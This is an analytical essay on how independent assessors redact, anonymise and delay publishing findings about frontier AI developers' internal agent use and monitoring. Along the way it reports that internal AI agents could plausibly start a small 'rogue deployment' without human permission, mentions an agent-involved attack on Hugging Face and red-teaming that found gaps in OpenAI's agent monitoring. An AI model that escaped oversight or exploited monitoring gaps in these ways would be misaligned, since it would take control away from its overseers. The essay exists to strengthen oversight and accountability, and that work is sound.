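1. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their raw chains of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before it answers. It also supplied non-public information about what the models could do, how staff used and monitored AI inside the company, and how fast the technology was improving.
2. METR prepared a private report for each company.
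3. Each company decided which of its non-public facts METR could disclose.
4. METR wrote the public report, which also drew on its own tests and on published sources.
5. One week before the planned publication date, METR sent the companies a draft as a courtesy. It made minor corrections and added some information in response to their comments.

The companies could keep a fact out of the public report, but they could not veto the report or stop METR from stating a conclusion. Reviewers reporting on a single company have often had weaker rights. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) states that Anthropic could have vetoed the review or redacted any part of it, although it did neither.

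METR concluded that AI agents inside the companies could plausibly have started a small "rogue deployment" (a set of agents running without human knowledge or permission), but could not have made it very hard for the companies to find and shut down.

The report is only partly anonymous. METR names the four participants and attributes some facts to individual companies. *Frontier AI models are already misbehaving*, by the advocacy group Secure AI Now, quotes Google's statement in the report that its staff use AI in "almost all work that involves writing code", along with similar statements by Anthropic and OpenAI. But METR states its main conclusion for the four companies as a group, so a reader can't tell which company was most likely to have a rogue deployment. This division is sensible, because being ranked the riskiest would hurt Google much more than admitting that its programmers use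 AI.

METR also mixed incidents of misbehaviour from public documents, private reports by the companies, and its own tests, according to its *Progress Report March* (2026). Secure AI Now counts 44 of these incidents. Mixing the sources makes it hard to work out how many incidents any one company reported, which protects the companies that were most open with METR.

### The limits METR acknowledges

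METR wrote that it had not designed the pilot to provide robust accountability. Companies could redact or anonymise any non-public information about themselves. METR noted a redaction only if it judged the missing information highly relevant to its conclusions about risk, and it called this judgement subjective.

In a redaction statement at the front of the report, METR says that the companies removed nothing important to its conclusions, apart from exceptions noted in the text. This is METR's opinion of what was important. METR also says the companies removed a number of interesting details that supported its main claims, and it did not mark where. Removing supporting details is less harmful than removing evidence against the claims, but it leaves readers with less to check.

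METR also set a relatively high bar for contesting redactions, because its work depends on good relations with the companies. For the same reason, it sometimes left out an unflattering claim that was neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant. These omissions would bias the report only if METR was less strict about flattering claims, which outsiders cannot check.

Finally, METR tried not to invite conspicuous comparisons between the companies on capabilities or safety. This makes companies less afraid of looking worse than a rival, but it can hide a large gap between them, which may be an important finding about the industry. METR did report that monitoring systems varied in quality. If one company monitored nearly all its agents and another monitored hardly any, an assessor could report that at least one participant monitors nearly all its agents. This would show the other companies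 that such broad monitoring is possible, without naming anyone.

METR stands by its conclusions despite these limits. It deserves credit for publishing the limits, since outsiders could not have discovered most of them. METR wants future assessments to have clearer standards for what companies disclose to the assessor and to the public. Secure AI Now blames the limits on voluntary cooperation and wants Congress to make such assessments mandatory.

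### How silent exit can bias an industry-wide finding

METR let each company withdraw from the pilot without public disclosure at any point before the company approved the use of its non-public information. METR prepared the private reports before the companies gave that approval, so a company could have read METR's verdict and then withdrawn.

Suppose ten companies join an assessment and two of them have seriously neglected their monitoring. If one of those two leaves after reading its private report, the assessor will report the problem at one company in nine, or 11%, when the true figure is 20%. If both leave, the assessor can truthfully report that none of the remaining companies had the problem. Companies may also leave for innocent reasons, such as a merger or cautious legal advice, but those with bad reports have more reason to leave, so departures will usually make the industry look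 safer than it is.

There is no public evidence that any company left METR's pilot, but under these terms there would be none even if one had. The redaction statement covers only the participating companies, so it would still be true if a fifth company had withdrawn and taken all its information with it.

This bias matters more for the reassuring half of METR's conclusion, that agents could not make a rogue deployment highly robust. That finding covers only the companies METR reported on, and agents at a missing company might be able to do so. METR's other finding, that agents at these four companies could plausibly start a small rogue deployment, would still hold even if a worse company were missing.

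METR could not easily fix this by announcing that nobody had left. If it made the announcement after one assessment but not after the next, readers would infer that someone had left. METR similarly warns staff in its confidentiality policy that confirming they do *not* have access to something "reveals information by exclusion".

Letting companies withdraw silently also removes the pressure that comes from people distrusting silence, because customers can't ask why a company left an assessment they have never heard of. The right to do so was probably still worth granting in a pilot, since the companies were joining an untried process and without that right there might have been no report.

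Later assessments could still let companies withdraw, but move the deadline for doing so silently. A company might be free to leave without any announcement until the assessor sends its private report, and after that only with a public notice. A company that came to distrust the assessor could then still leave quietly, but it couldn't wait to see the result and do the same because it disliked it. The assessor should also publish how many companies began and how many finished. If five began and the report names only four, people may suspect a developer that never took part, but that developer can say it wasn't involved.

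### Why averages leak

An average may be unsafe to publish even though it contains no names. In its August rating, GuideLight gave five companies overall scores of 2.50, 2.50, 1.50, 0.83 and 0.67 out of 5. Suppose these scores were secret and an assessor published their mean. They add up to 8.00, so the mean is 1.60.

The company with the lowest score then leaves, and the other four score exactly the same in the next round. Their scores add up to 7.33, and the new mean is 1.83. Anyone who has both reports can calculate the missing score:

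5 × 1.60 − 4 × 1.83 = 8.00 − 7.32 = 0.68.

The true score is 0.67, and the difference comes from rounding the second mean. If each of GuideLight's six practices gets a whole-number grade, readers can still work out the exact score, because the average of six whole numbers can be 0.67 or 0.83 but nothing in between. If both reports list the participants, readers also know which company the score belongs to.

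In practice the other four scores would probably change a little between rounds. If each could change by up to 0.25 in either direction, their total could change by up to 1.00, and the missing score could be anything from 0 to about 1.67. Readers would still know that the company that left scored in the bottom third of the scale.

Participants can work out more than the public because they know their own scores. A company that scored 2.50 can subtract it from the total and learn that the other four average about 1.38. If it can also guess three of those four scores from what the companies publish, it can calculate the last one.

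Findings stated in words can reveal information about individual companies in similar ways. If an assessor reports that none of the participants has a containment plan, every reader knows that each of them lacks one. According to Secure AI Now, METR was not aware of any company that strictly required human oversight of its agents' actions, and a reader can apply that to all four participants. A phrase such as "one other participant" identifies the company if the same paragraph has already named the other three. METR's policy also discourages staff from saying, outside official communications, that no laboratory has anything close to a given capability, because a listener who knows that METR is testing an unreleased model would learn something about that model.

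### Protecting companies in a small group

Statistical offices have the same problem when they publish figures on an industry with only a few firms. They commonly set a minimum number of contributors and a limit on how much any one may contribute, and they publish some figures only as ranges.

The minimum group size determines how many participants would have to pool their scores to expose another. In a group of two, each company can calculate the other's score from the mean. In a group of three, two companies can expose the third, and in a group of five it takes four. Companies whose scores outsiders can easily guess don't protect the rest, so if two of five developers publish enough for anyone to estimate their scores, the other three have only the protection of a group of three.

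A dominance limit caps one company's share of a total. Suppose five companies report 100 incidents between them, of which one company had 70, another had 15, and the other three had 5 each. The company with 15 can subtract its own incidents to learn that the largest contributor had at most 85. If it also knows that the other three had few incidents, its estimate of the largest contributor's count can get very close to 70. A 25% limit would stop the assessor from publishing this total. Where every company counts equally, as in an average of scores, a 25% limit requires at least four companies.

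Ranges work well if they are wide enough. The table shows what readers could learn about GuideLight's five scores from different ways of publishing them, again assuming that one company leaves and the rest stay the same.

| What the assessor publishes | What readers can work out |
|---|---|
| Means of 1.60, then 1.83 | The company that left scored 0.67 |
| Means rounded to the nearest half: 1.5, then 2.0 | It scored no more than 1.75 |
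| "Between 1 and 2" both times | Nothing about its score |
| The median of the five, 1.50 | One company scored exactly 1.50 |
| The lowest and highest scores, 0.67 and 2.50 | The exact scores at both ends, but not whose they are |

The rounded means in the second row still reveal that the company that withdrew scored at most 1.75. A rounded mean of 1.5 implies a total of at most 8.75 for the five companies, and a rounded mean of 2.0 implies a total of at least 7.00 for the remaining four. The wide range in the third row avoids this disclosure, but it would also hide an improvement from 1.1 to 1.9, which a regulator would want to see.

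Adding random noise to the mean is another standard technique, but it does not suit a group this small. Changing one company's score from 0 to 5 moves the mean of five companies by one point. Noise large enough to hide that change would make the mean nearly useless.

Under fixed membership, companies commit in advance to several rounds, and the assessor publishes trends only for those that completed all of them. Each published mean then covers the same companies, so readers can't work out one company's score by comparing means. If a company drops out, the assessor should not recalculate the earlier mean without it, since publishing both versions would reveal its score.

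Fixed membership is hard to combine with silent exit. METR tentatively plans to repeat its assessment in late 2026. The first four participants are publicly known, so if the next report covers only three of them, readers will notice that the fourth is missing. Silent exit can therefore protect a company only in the first round it joins. After that, it makes more sense to ask for a commitment to two or three rounds and to announce any departure.

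Because there are only about a dozen frontier developers, these rules prevent most detailed breakdowns. An assessor could publish a range covering all of them, but separating American from Chinese developers, or open from closed models, could leave only three or four companies in a group. The assessor could give those separate figures to a regulator instead.

### The former antitrust safe harbour

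For three decades, American competition authorities had rules that resembled these limits. In 1993 the Department of Justice and the Federal Trade Commission published a "safety zone" for surveys of prices and costs in health care, and they expanded it in 1996. Except in extraordinary circumstances, they would not challenge an exchange of information that met its conditions, as the American Action Forum, a policy institute, explains:

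- A third party, such as a trade association, managed the survey.
- The data were more than three months old.
- At least five providers contributed to each statistic.
- No provider accounted for more than 25% of a statistic.
- Nobody could identify an individual provider's data from the published figures.

Other industries came to rely on the same conditions. In 2014 the Federal Trade Commission applied them generally, according to WilmerHale's *To Share or Not to Share* (2023).

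METR's pilot would have fallen outside the zone because it had only four participants and most of its information was between two and three months old when the report came out. This did not make the report unlawful, since the zone covered prices and costs, and companies could lawfully exchange information outside it. But four is a small group by comparison, since the authorities thought that even hospitals' old price data needed at least five contributors.

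The Department of Justice withdrew the policy on 3 February 2023, and the Federal Trade Commission followed that July. Doha Mekki, a senior official at the department, had explained the reasons on 2 February. McDermott Will & Emery's *DOJ Signals Heightened Scrutiny on Information Exchanges* reports her argument that a third party can make an exchange more harmful to competition, and that algorithms have made older data more valuable to rivals. She also no longer regarded five contributors as sufficient protection. Companies can now use algorithms to work backwards from combined figures to a rival's data, according to a summary of her speech on JD Supra. Frontier AI developers presumably have more of the technical skill this requires than most hospitals do.

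The department issued no replacement and said it would judge each case separately, according to the law firm Pillsbury. The old conditions are still a useful starting point for protecting companies' identities, but meeting them no longer protects anyone from a lawsuit. For an assessment of safety processes, the commercial sensitivity of the report's contents matters more than whether it covers four companies or five.

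### The Global Network Initiative

METR kept its overall judgement of each company private, whereas the Global Network Initiative (GNI) publishes a judgement on each company by name but keeps much of the evidence private. GNI is a consortium of technology companies, human rights organisations, investors and academics, founded in 2008. Its members promise to protect users' privacy and freedom of expression, especially when governments demand data or ask companies to remove content.

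Outside assessors examine each company in the Global Network Initiative (GNI) every two to three years. GNI's board then decides whether the company is making a "good faith effort" to follow its principles "with improvement over time" (GNI, *The Assessment Toolkit*, 2025). The 2021/2022 cycle covered 11 companies. The assessors read thousands of pages of documents, held 114 interviews and studied 88 cases (GNI, *GNI Releases Public Report on 2021/2022 Independent Company Assessments*, 2023). They averaged about ten interviews and eight cases per company.

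The Global Network Initiative's public report for that cycle, *The GNI Principles at Work* (2023), has a section on each of the 11 companies with the board's decision, as well as case studies. The assessors' full reports and the companies' internal documents stay private. The board can also make recommendations to a company after reviewing the assessment, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Tech & telecom companies make progress implementing the GNI Principles*.

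Readers therefore know each company's result, but all 30 decisions the board has published were favourable, over four cycles covering 3, 5, 11 and 11 companies. The decisions may all have been right, since a company that joins voluntarily and prepares for years ought to be able to show good faith. But a customer comparing Google with Microsoft learns no more from two favourable decisions than from an average. The case studies are more useful because they describe what companies did when a government made a demand.

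Campaigners have disagreed about the value of these results. When the board found in January 2014 that Google, Microsoft and Yahoo all complied, the digital rights group Access welcomed the report and noted GNI's "sector-leading efforts" (Access Now, *Access welcomes the first round of GNI assessments*). But GNI acknowledged in its *Public report on the independent assessment process for Google, Microsoft and Yahoo* (2014) that the companies had withheld some information from the assessors by claiming attorney–client privilege.

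The Electronic Frontier Foundation, another digital rights group, had already left GNI in October 2013, after Edward Snowden's disclosures about American surveillance. It argued that no audit, however independent, would uncover what governments secretly forced companies to do. Yahoo's case later gave this argument some support. In July 2016 GNI announced that Yahoo had passed its assessment again. That October, Reuters reported that in 2015 Yahoo had secretly searched all its users' incoming email on behalf of American intelligence. Yahoo called the report misleading.

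AI assessors could follow GNI in publishing a decision on each company by name, but they should set a more demanding standard. GNI's "good faith effort" is so broad that a company could fail much of its assessment and still pass. A report could instead state, for each named company, whether it has a written containment plan and whether staff followed it in the cases the assessor sampled. The assessor could report more sensitive matters, such as how often monitoring failed, as a range for the whole group. Companies would resist the named findings, but they would find it hard to argue that disclosing whether a plan exists reveals a trade secret.

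### What readers can learn from an aggregate

Aggregate findings can show legislators and regulators that a problem is common enough to need a general rule. Secure AI Now used METR's findings this way when it pointed out that nearly every AI bill in Congress concerned tests before a model's public release, while METR had found risks in models that companies were already using internally. METR's president also took similar evidence to Congress. *Chris Painter's testimony to the U.S. Senate on AI agent incidents* (Painter, 2026) covered the attack on Hugging Face and patterns across the industry. Senators can decide that all companies should monitor their agents without knowing which one had the weakest monitoring. But a regulator enforcing that rule would need to know, so it should have a right to the private reports.

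An aggregate is much less useful to a customer. If GuideLight's scores were secret, a bank choosing a supplier would see the same mean of 1.60 whether the supplier had scored 2.50 or 0.67. The bank also shouldn't treat participation as a mark of quality, because METR's four companies took part without having to pass anything. But it can use the group's findings to decide what to ask. If an assessor reports that only some participants monitor all their internal agents, the bank can ask its supplier whether it is one of them, and ask to see the relevant page of the supplier's private report before signing.

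The public can learn from an aggregate report that a risk exists at leading companies, and the evidence is better than the companies' own statements. It learns nothing about developers that did not take part. If companies could withdraw without public notice, the public should be more cautious about reassuring findings than alarming ones. Each participant can also suggest that a bad finding was about one of the others. With only four participants, though, a journalist can ask them all the same question and publish the answers, along with any refusals to answer.

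## Redacting a report on one company

A report on several companies can describe problems without identifying which company had them. In a report on one company, readers know whose monitoring failed, so the assessor can protect secret details only by leaving them out. The company usually knows better than the assessor which details are secret, but it also has the most to gain from removing those that make it look bad.

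### Sorting the facts before drafting

The assessor and the company can agree more easily on what is confidential before anyone has written a critical paragraph. Once the paragraph exists, a company that dislikes it will look for a confidential detail in it, and will probably find one. To avoid this, the assessor can first list the bare facts it expects to use. Each side then separately gives every fact one of four labels, which cover nearly all cases, and the two discuss only the facts they labelled differently.

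| Kind of fact | Question to ask | What usually goes | What usually stays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helps an attacker | Could someone use it to do harm? | Where a weakness is and how it works | That it existed, how serious it was, how long it lasted |
| Trade secret | Could a competitor build something better with it? | Training methods, volumes of use | Percentages, ranges, what staff did |
| Personal data | Does it identify someone whom readers don't need to identify? | Names, and job titles that only one person holds | The decision, and roughly how senior the person was |
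| Merely embarrassing | Could an outsider do anything with it except criticise? | Nothing | All of it |

The location of a weakness is much less useful to an attacker once the company has fixed it, so a redaction that hides the location should have an expiry date. The report should also say who established that the fix works. METR and Redwood Research tested OpenAI's agent monitoring in a summer pilot. OpenAI later told them that it had patched all the vulnerabilities affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified this, CNA reported. If they had written only that OpenAI had fixed the problems, readers would have mistaken the company's claim for the assessors' finding.

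Companies can apply the trade-secret label more broadly than any other ground for redaction. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) is METR and Redwood's account of the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI cited intellectual property when it removed some figures and some background on how it had trained the main model involved. It also allowed only 30 direct quotations of the agents' reasoning in the public report, down from more than 100 in the private one. A cap is a strange way to protect a secret, because publishing 30 excerpts does not make the others more confidential. Rivals would not have gained much by training their own models on a hundred short excerpts, if that was OpenAI's concern.

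Outside companies may need the same protection as individuals. Wijk and colleagues left out some of the search terms OpenAI had used to select records, because the terms named outside services that nobody had publicly connected with the attack.

Two facts that are harmless separately can also reveal a secret together. Suppose a report states that a company monitors 60% of its agents' actions and, twenty pages later, that the monitor checked 9 million actions in May. A competitor could divide 9 million by 0.6 to get the total, 15 million actions, and learn how heavily the company uses its own agents. The report should keep the percentage, which matters for safety, and drop the count. Somebody has to check the finished draft for such pairs, because sorting the facts one at a time will not catch them.

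### Rewriting a sentence to keep the finding

Many facts are both embarrassing and sensitive, and a company may then ask to remove the whole sentence. Usually the assessor can remove the sensitive part and keep the rest. Here is an invented sentence from a private report:

> Between 3 and 19 May, the monitor skipped all 2.1 million actions that agents took through the Larkspur build tool, 12% of the total. This happened because Jan Visser had excluded the tool to save money and his manager ignored three reports about it for 11 days.

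The tool's name would help an attacker. The count is a trade secret, because with the percentage it gives the total (2.1 million divided by 0.12 is 17.5 million). Visser's name is personal data. The manager's 11 days are only embarrassing. The public version could read:

> For 17 days in May, the monitor skipped about 12% of agents' actions because an employee had switched off part of it to save money. A manager ignored three reports about this for 11 days.

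The company might prefer the wording "monitoring coverage was temporarily reduced for operational reasons". This protects the same secrets, but readers could not tell whether the gap lasted 17 days or 17 minutes, or that anyone had reported it.

An assessor can test a rewritten passage on two colleagues who are cleared to read the private report but have not read it. One reads the original passage, the other reads the public version, and each rates how serious the problem is. If the reader of the public version gives a clearly lower rating, the rewriting has probably removed part of the finding along with the secret.

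Where Wijk and colleagues could not quote the agents' reasoning, they paraphrased it in curly brackets, adding angle brackets inside where they were unsure what the agent had meant. They also replaced a number in one agent's name with "[big]" because OpenAI considered the number sensitive. Readers lose little from such changes and can see where each one is.

Redacting a method does more damage than redacting a number. Wijk and colleagues estimated how much of the agents' activity was missing from their records because of one technical fault. A calculation gave 7.5%, which they thought was too high, and they settled on 3% to 4%. OpenAI removed part of the method and all of the reasons for lowering the figure, so readers can check neither. But the assessors had also drawn 100 of the agents' messages at random and searched the records for the agent that wrote each one. They published this second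 method in detail, and its results were consistent with the lower figure. When a company insists on hiding how an assessor reached an important number, finding another method that can be published is well worth the effort.

### Three engagements compared

Assessors have worked under very different redaction terms, even with the same company. The table compares three engagements. In the first, Anthropic wrote the main report, arguing that its models posed a very low risk of sabotage, meaning actions the models take on their own that contribute significantly to a later catastrophe. METR reviewed the argument for Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 (METR, 2025) and the one for Claude Opus 4.6 (METR, 2026). The second is the Hugging Face inquiry, and the third is the summer pilot, which Rein and Kaufman (2026) describe in *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems*.

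| | Anthropic's sabotage risk reports | Hugging Face inquiry | OpenAI monitoring pilot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access | The unredacted report and other materials | About 1,300 records of agents' actions and reasoning, over 70,000 of their messages and files, and nine researchers | Internal code, monitor settings, documentation, and about a dozen staff |
| Time | About a month in 2026, from the first version of the report to METR's published review | Six days on site over three visits; four weeks from agreement to publication | Three weeks |
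| Company's rights | Anthropic redacted its own report | OpenAI could redact anything non-public except the broad scope and terms | OpenAI could redact sensitive information from a broad public summary of a 61-page report |
| What readers learned about redactions | Whether METR thought them justified | Notes in the text and a one-sentence statement | That the assessors could not independently disclose them |

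The Anthropic reviews gave readers the most help with redactions. METR saw both the full and the redacted drafts of the 2025 report, so it could give readers an outside opinion on the passages they could not see. It found that the reasons Anthropic had given publicly justified the redactions on balance, and that the public version marked them accurately.

But Anthropic had chosen the argument and most of the evidence, so a reviewer could easily miss a problem that neither version mentions. Asking the company questions makes this less likely. For a different Anthropic report, METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) lists among its evidence Anthropic's answers to more than two dozen questions, along with five passages missing from the public version. METR also tried to indicate wherever its conclusions drew on non-public evidence, which any reviewer could do with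 almost no extra effort.

In the Hugging Face inquiry, the assessors wrote their own account, and their description of the gaps in their evidence mattered more than the redactions. They began with about 80 records selected by OpenAI and received about 200 more before the end of the first visit. In their first draft, they said they could not draw confident conclusions. They then asked for broader data, but offered to proceed without it if they could describe the gaps clearly. OpenAI chose to have them proceed without it because collecting everything would have taken much longer.

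During the second visit, the assessors searched their records for the agents that had written 15 messages about the attack, and found only three of those agents. In their next draft, they warned that they could be missing important events. OpenAI repeated the analysis on a larger sample, found that the records covered only about 30% of the activity, and invited the assessors back to see a set that turned out to be nearly complete. OpenAI deserves credit for this, but the warning probably helped too, because OpenAI would otherwise have had to publish its own account of the attack alongside an outside report that called the evidence incomplete.

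The pilot gave the assessors the deepest access to OpenAI's systems, but the public learned the least from it. Rein and Kaufman's 61 pages went to OpenAI's researchers and security staff. The assessors said they had not intended the pilot to make the monitoring system fully transparent to the public, according to UA.News' *Evaluators find vulnerabilities in OpenAI monitoring system*. That is reasonable for an exercise that mainly produces a list of things to fix, but readers of the public summary cannot tell whether a fact is missing because the assessors never looked into it, left it out for brevity, or had to remove it.

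Developers can give deep access without such terms. The assessors told CNA's readers that they expected more transparency in future, and in November OpenAI agreed to let Apollo explain how redactions affected its conclusions.

### Changing the tone without removing a fact

A company can improve a report about itself without redacting anything. Take the invented monitoring gap again. An assessor might write:

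> A manager ignored three reports for 11 days while the monitor skipped 12% of agents' actions. The company closed the gap after 17 days.

After a round of comments, the passage might become:

> The company has closed a 17-day gap in which its monitor skipped 12% of agents' actions. Staff reported the gap three times, and a manager acted on their reports 11 days later.

The second version keeps every fact and figure but changes a description of negligence into a description of a problem that staff found and the company solved. A statement that the company removed nothing would be true of both versions. Moving a finding from the summary to an appendix has a similar effect, as does comparing a company with its past instead of its promises.

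Wijk and colleagues disclosed that they edited their report's structure, emphasis, clarity and tone in response to OpenAI's feedback. In one footnote, they admit that fear of deterring developers affected their judgement calls and also thank OpenAI for being very forthcoming. OpenAI may fully deserve the thanks, but given the admission, readers can't tell how much of the report's friendly tone comes from the evidence.

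The timetable made this harder. OpenAI sent comments or redactions on 2, 12, 20 and 24 August, while the inquiry was still going on. On 12 August, it sent both and invited the assessors back to see the fuller records. Nothing suggests that OpenAI made the invitation depend on the wording, but assessors who need another visit have a reason to accept the wording a company prefers. They could avoid this by first sending the company only a list of gaps in the evidence, and sending a draft after they have finished collecting data.

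Some feedback from the company makes a report more accurate, because its engineers know its systems better than a visitor does and an assessor who has had six days will get things wrong. Corrections should come from technical staff, with evidence, and redaction requests from security or legal staff, with one of the agreed labels. The assessor need not answer comments on tone. In June 2026, METR (2026) warned readers of its evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol that OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to review and approve the post. Lawyers may well be able to identify a trade secret, but the communications team should not have the power to approve a report, because its job is to make the company look good.

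Assessors can also make changes visible by making a dated list of findings and grades before sending out a draft, then publishing any grade that changed and why. METR has gone further with some of Anthropic's reports. It published reviews of two versions of the Opus 4.6 sabotage report, with an appendix on how the reviews differed. For the report on automated research, METR (2026) published both an original and an updated review. It recommended the original, which covers Anthropic's text as METR first received it.

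None of this reveals what the assessors left out of the first draft. Wijk and colleagues said the working relationship had affected their drafting as well as their editing, and comparing drafts would show only the effect on editing. A colleague who has no dealings with the company could read the evidence and write a one-page summary before seeing the draft. If the summary is much harsher than the draft, the assessors should find out why.

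### A model redaction statement

The Hugging Face report states on its first page that, except where the text notes otherwise, OpenAI "redacted no additional information that was important to our conclusions". The two sides had agreed to look for wording to describe each redaction. If OpenAI had removed something important and they had failed to agree on a description, the first-page statement would have had to disclose this, so OpenAI had a reason to accept a fair description in the text.

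The statement is short and hard to miss, but it does not list the kinds of material OpenAI removed, and readers have to collect the notes from a report of about 90 pages. It also does not cover tone, which the report discusses separately.

METR's report on GPT-5 had the opposite problem. In answer to a reader's question in an online forum, Lucas Sato listed three things METR had redacted: details of a checklist of assurances, some longer extracts of the model's reasoning, and some context about an interim report. He added that none of the redactions had affected METR's conclusions or tone. His answer contains most of what a good statement needs, but it belongs in the report, because few readers will look for it in the comments.

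Readers also need to know who has seen the full text, since those people could object if the public version were misleading. After an exercise that tested Anthropic's monitoring of its agents, METR (2026) disclosed that Anthropic had received the 26-page report and that some of METR's own staff had received a redacted version. Most of the assessor's colleagues therefore could not check the public summary against the full report.

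A fuller statement might look like this:

> The assessors removed 14 passages at the developer's request and marked the place of each with a note. Nine would have helped an attacker, four would have revealed training methods, and one would have identified an employee. The assessors disagreed with one removal, in Section 3. They would reach the same conclusions from the published evidence alone, except for finding 4, where the published evidence is weaker than the evidence they saw. The developer commented on two drafts. The assessors corrected five factual errors and changed no finding or grade for any other reason. The developer's board and head of security have read the full report, as has one senior colleague of the assessors who did not work on it. No regulator has read it.

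None of the American state laws requires anyone to say whether the missing material matters, so the contract has to give the assessor the right to publish the second paragraph. The developer should have no power to edit it.

The statement should also make clear that it covers only the assessors' report. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* mentions that work by METR and Redwood informed its analysis. Wijk and colleagues had not seen OpenAI's report before publication, and checking its claims was outside their scope, but a hurried reader could take the mention as their endorsement of the report.

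An assessor working under terms like those of the summer pilot could not publish most of this statement. It could still write that "the developer had the right to remove information from this summary, and the assessors may not say whether it did". If the assessor includes that sentence in every report it writes on such terms, the sentence does not reveal whether the developer removed anything from a particular report, and readers still know how cautious to be.

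### When the removed fact is the main evidence

The hardest case for a redaction statement is a finding that depends mostly on material the company removed. METR's November report on Anthropic came close to this, because it lost most of its most useful evidence.

Suppose an assessor concludes that a developer cannot reliably stop a misbehaving model within an hour. The main evidence is an unannounced drill in which staff took six hours. The developer asks to remove all mention of the drill because it would show an attacker which alarms the staff missed. Without the drill, the only evidence left in the public report is an out-of-date procedure and one engineer's doubt that it would work.

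The statement "The redactions do not affect our conclusions" would mislead nearly all readers here, although it would be literally true, because the assessors have seen the drill and still believe what they wrote. Readers would assume that the published evidence was enough to support the conclusions, and the developer could then tell journalists that the assessors had based a serious accusation on an old document and one employee's opinion.

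The model statement does better because it asks whether the assessors would reach the same conclusion from the published evidence alone. They would not, so its second paragraph has to say so:

> Finding 4 depends mainly on evidence that the assessors removed at the developer's request. The published evidence shows only that the written procedure is out of date. The assessors have high confidence in the finding, but a reader who has only the published evidence should have low confidence in it.

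Before accepting this, the assessor should try harder to rewrite the passage. For example, "In an unannounced drill, staff took several hours to stop the model" omits the alarms but keeps nearly all of the evidence. The developer might reply that disclosing even the delay would encourage an attacker. That is some reason to withhold the sentence until the developer has fixed the problem, but very little reason afterwards.

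If the developer still refuses, a second assessor could read the removed passage under the same confidentiality terms and state publicly whether it supports the finding. Readers would then have a second opinion, although both assessors would depend on developers for access. The first assessor should not drop the finding just because its evidence is secret, because otherwise a developer could remove any conclusion by declaring its evidence confidential.

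Readers have more reason to be suspicious when the finding is reassuring. A developer has no reason to want a false alarm in a report on itself, and an assessor that hopes to be invited back has little reason to raise one, but both could benefit from a false reassurance. If the staff in the drill had stopped the model in 20 minutes and the developer had removed that from the report, the statement would be just as honest, but a customer would be wise to ask for the evidence before relying on it.

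## Delaying publication and releasing findings in stages

Delaying publication withholds a finding only temporarily, whereas a redaction is usually permanent. A delay is often enough, because many findings are sensitive only until the developer fixes a weakness or releases a model. But a developer that can postpone a finding once may be able to keep postponing it, and people who don't know the finding exists won't notice the delay.

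### Four kinds of delay

An agreement can delay publication of a finding for a fixed time, until the developer fixes a fault, or until the developer releases a model. It can also set the order in which different audiences receive the finding, for example the security team first, then the board, a regulator and finally the public.

| Publication waits for | What the delay protects | How it becomes permanent | What prevents this |
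|---|---|---|---|
| A fixed date | The developer's time to correct errors and prepare a response | The two sides keep extending it, or the assessor's contract ends first | A cap on extensions, and a right to publish that outlasts the contract |
| The repair of a fault | People whom an attacker could harm in the meantime | The developer never completes the repair | A final date that applies even if the fault remains |
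| The release of a model | Commercial plans and unreleased technology | The developer abandons the model or uses it only internally | A final date, after which the assessor may publish the finding without the model's technical details |
| Earlier audiences | The chance for people who can fix the problem to act first | The finding stops at the board or the regulator | A date for each audience, agreed in advance |

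Publication depends on something the developer controls under every kind of delay except a fixed date. The other three kinds therefore also need a fixed date by which the findings must be published.

Delay can also mislead readers if bad news is held back longer than good news. Suppose an assessor reaches one reassuring and one critical finding on the first day of every month from January. It publishes reassuring findings after 30 days and critical ones after 180, because the developer needs time to fix the faults. By mid-June, the public will have read five reassuring findings and no critical ones, so the developer will look safer than it is, even though nobody has suppressed anything. The simplest remedy is to publish all findings from the same assessment on the same date. If a critical finding is too dangerous to publish then, the assessor should say that it is still to come.

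### Deadlines for software vulnerabilities

Security researchers have argued for decades about whether to delay publishing software flaws. If a researcher publishes a flaw immediately, attackers can use it before the vendor has a fix, but if the researcher tells only the vendor and waits, the vendor may do nothing. The usual compromise is coordinated disclosure, in which the researcher tells the vendor privately and sets a date for publication.

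The CERT Coordination Center normally publishes software flaws 45 days after first reporting them to the vendor, whether or not a fix exists. Project Zero, a team at Google that looks for flaws in widely used software, gives vendors 90 days. If the vendor issues a fix within that time, Project Zero waits another 30 days before publishing the details, to give users time to install the fix. If attackers are already using the flaw, the vendor gets only seven days.

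Extensions are short and conditional. In January 2015 Google's Project Zero published a flaw in Windows two days before Microsoft's scheduled fix, and Microsoft objected that this put Google's rules ahead of users. Google soon added a grace period of up to 14 days for vendors that commit to releasing a fix in that time. This is sensible because a vendor has to name a date to get the extension.

Project Zero publishes a flaw even if the vendor does nothing, and this threat seems to work. *A walk through Project Zero metrics* (Schoen, 2022) reported that vendors had fixed 351 of the 376 flaws the team reported under its standard deadline from 2019 to 2021. The average time to a fix fell from about 80 days to 52 over roughly three years. These figures come from the team itself, and vendors may have become faster for other reasons. But *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release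 Behavior* (Arora, Krishnan and colleagues, 2010) also found, across many vendors, that once a flaw became public, a vendor that had not yet fixed it was about two and a half times as likely to release a fix at any given moment.

Hardware flaws have needed much longer delays before publication. In June 2017, Google researchers told Intel and other chip makers about the processor flaws later known as Meltdown and Spectre. Google extended its publication deadline to 9 January 2018 because so many companies had to prepare fixes together, but rumours forced the companies to go public on 3 January. By then Intel had told some large customers but not the American government's computer emergency team, so who learned of the flaws first had depended more on Intel's business relationships than on the public interest.

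OpenAI now faces the same questions when it finds software flaws. OpenAI's *Patch the Planet* describes two months of work in autumn 2026 on critical vulnerabilities in PHP, a programming language that runs many websites. The security firm Calif found one of them with OpenAI's model GPT-5.6 Sol. PHP's maintainers led the repairs, and companies such as Cloudflare prepared protections before the public announcement. According to *AI-found bugs are expected to rise* (Zorz, 2026), OpenAI used this experience to develop a five-stage plan in which a program's maintainers decide who learns of a flaw first.

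Another security company, Wiz, independently discovered both PHP vulnerabilities. An attacker might have done the same. As AI models make flaws easier to find, keeping a flaw secret will protect users for less time, which is a reason to shorten deadlines.

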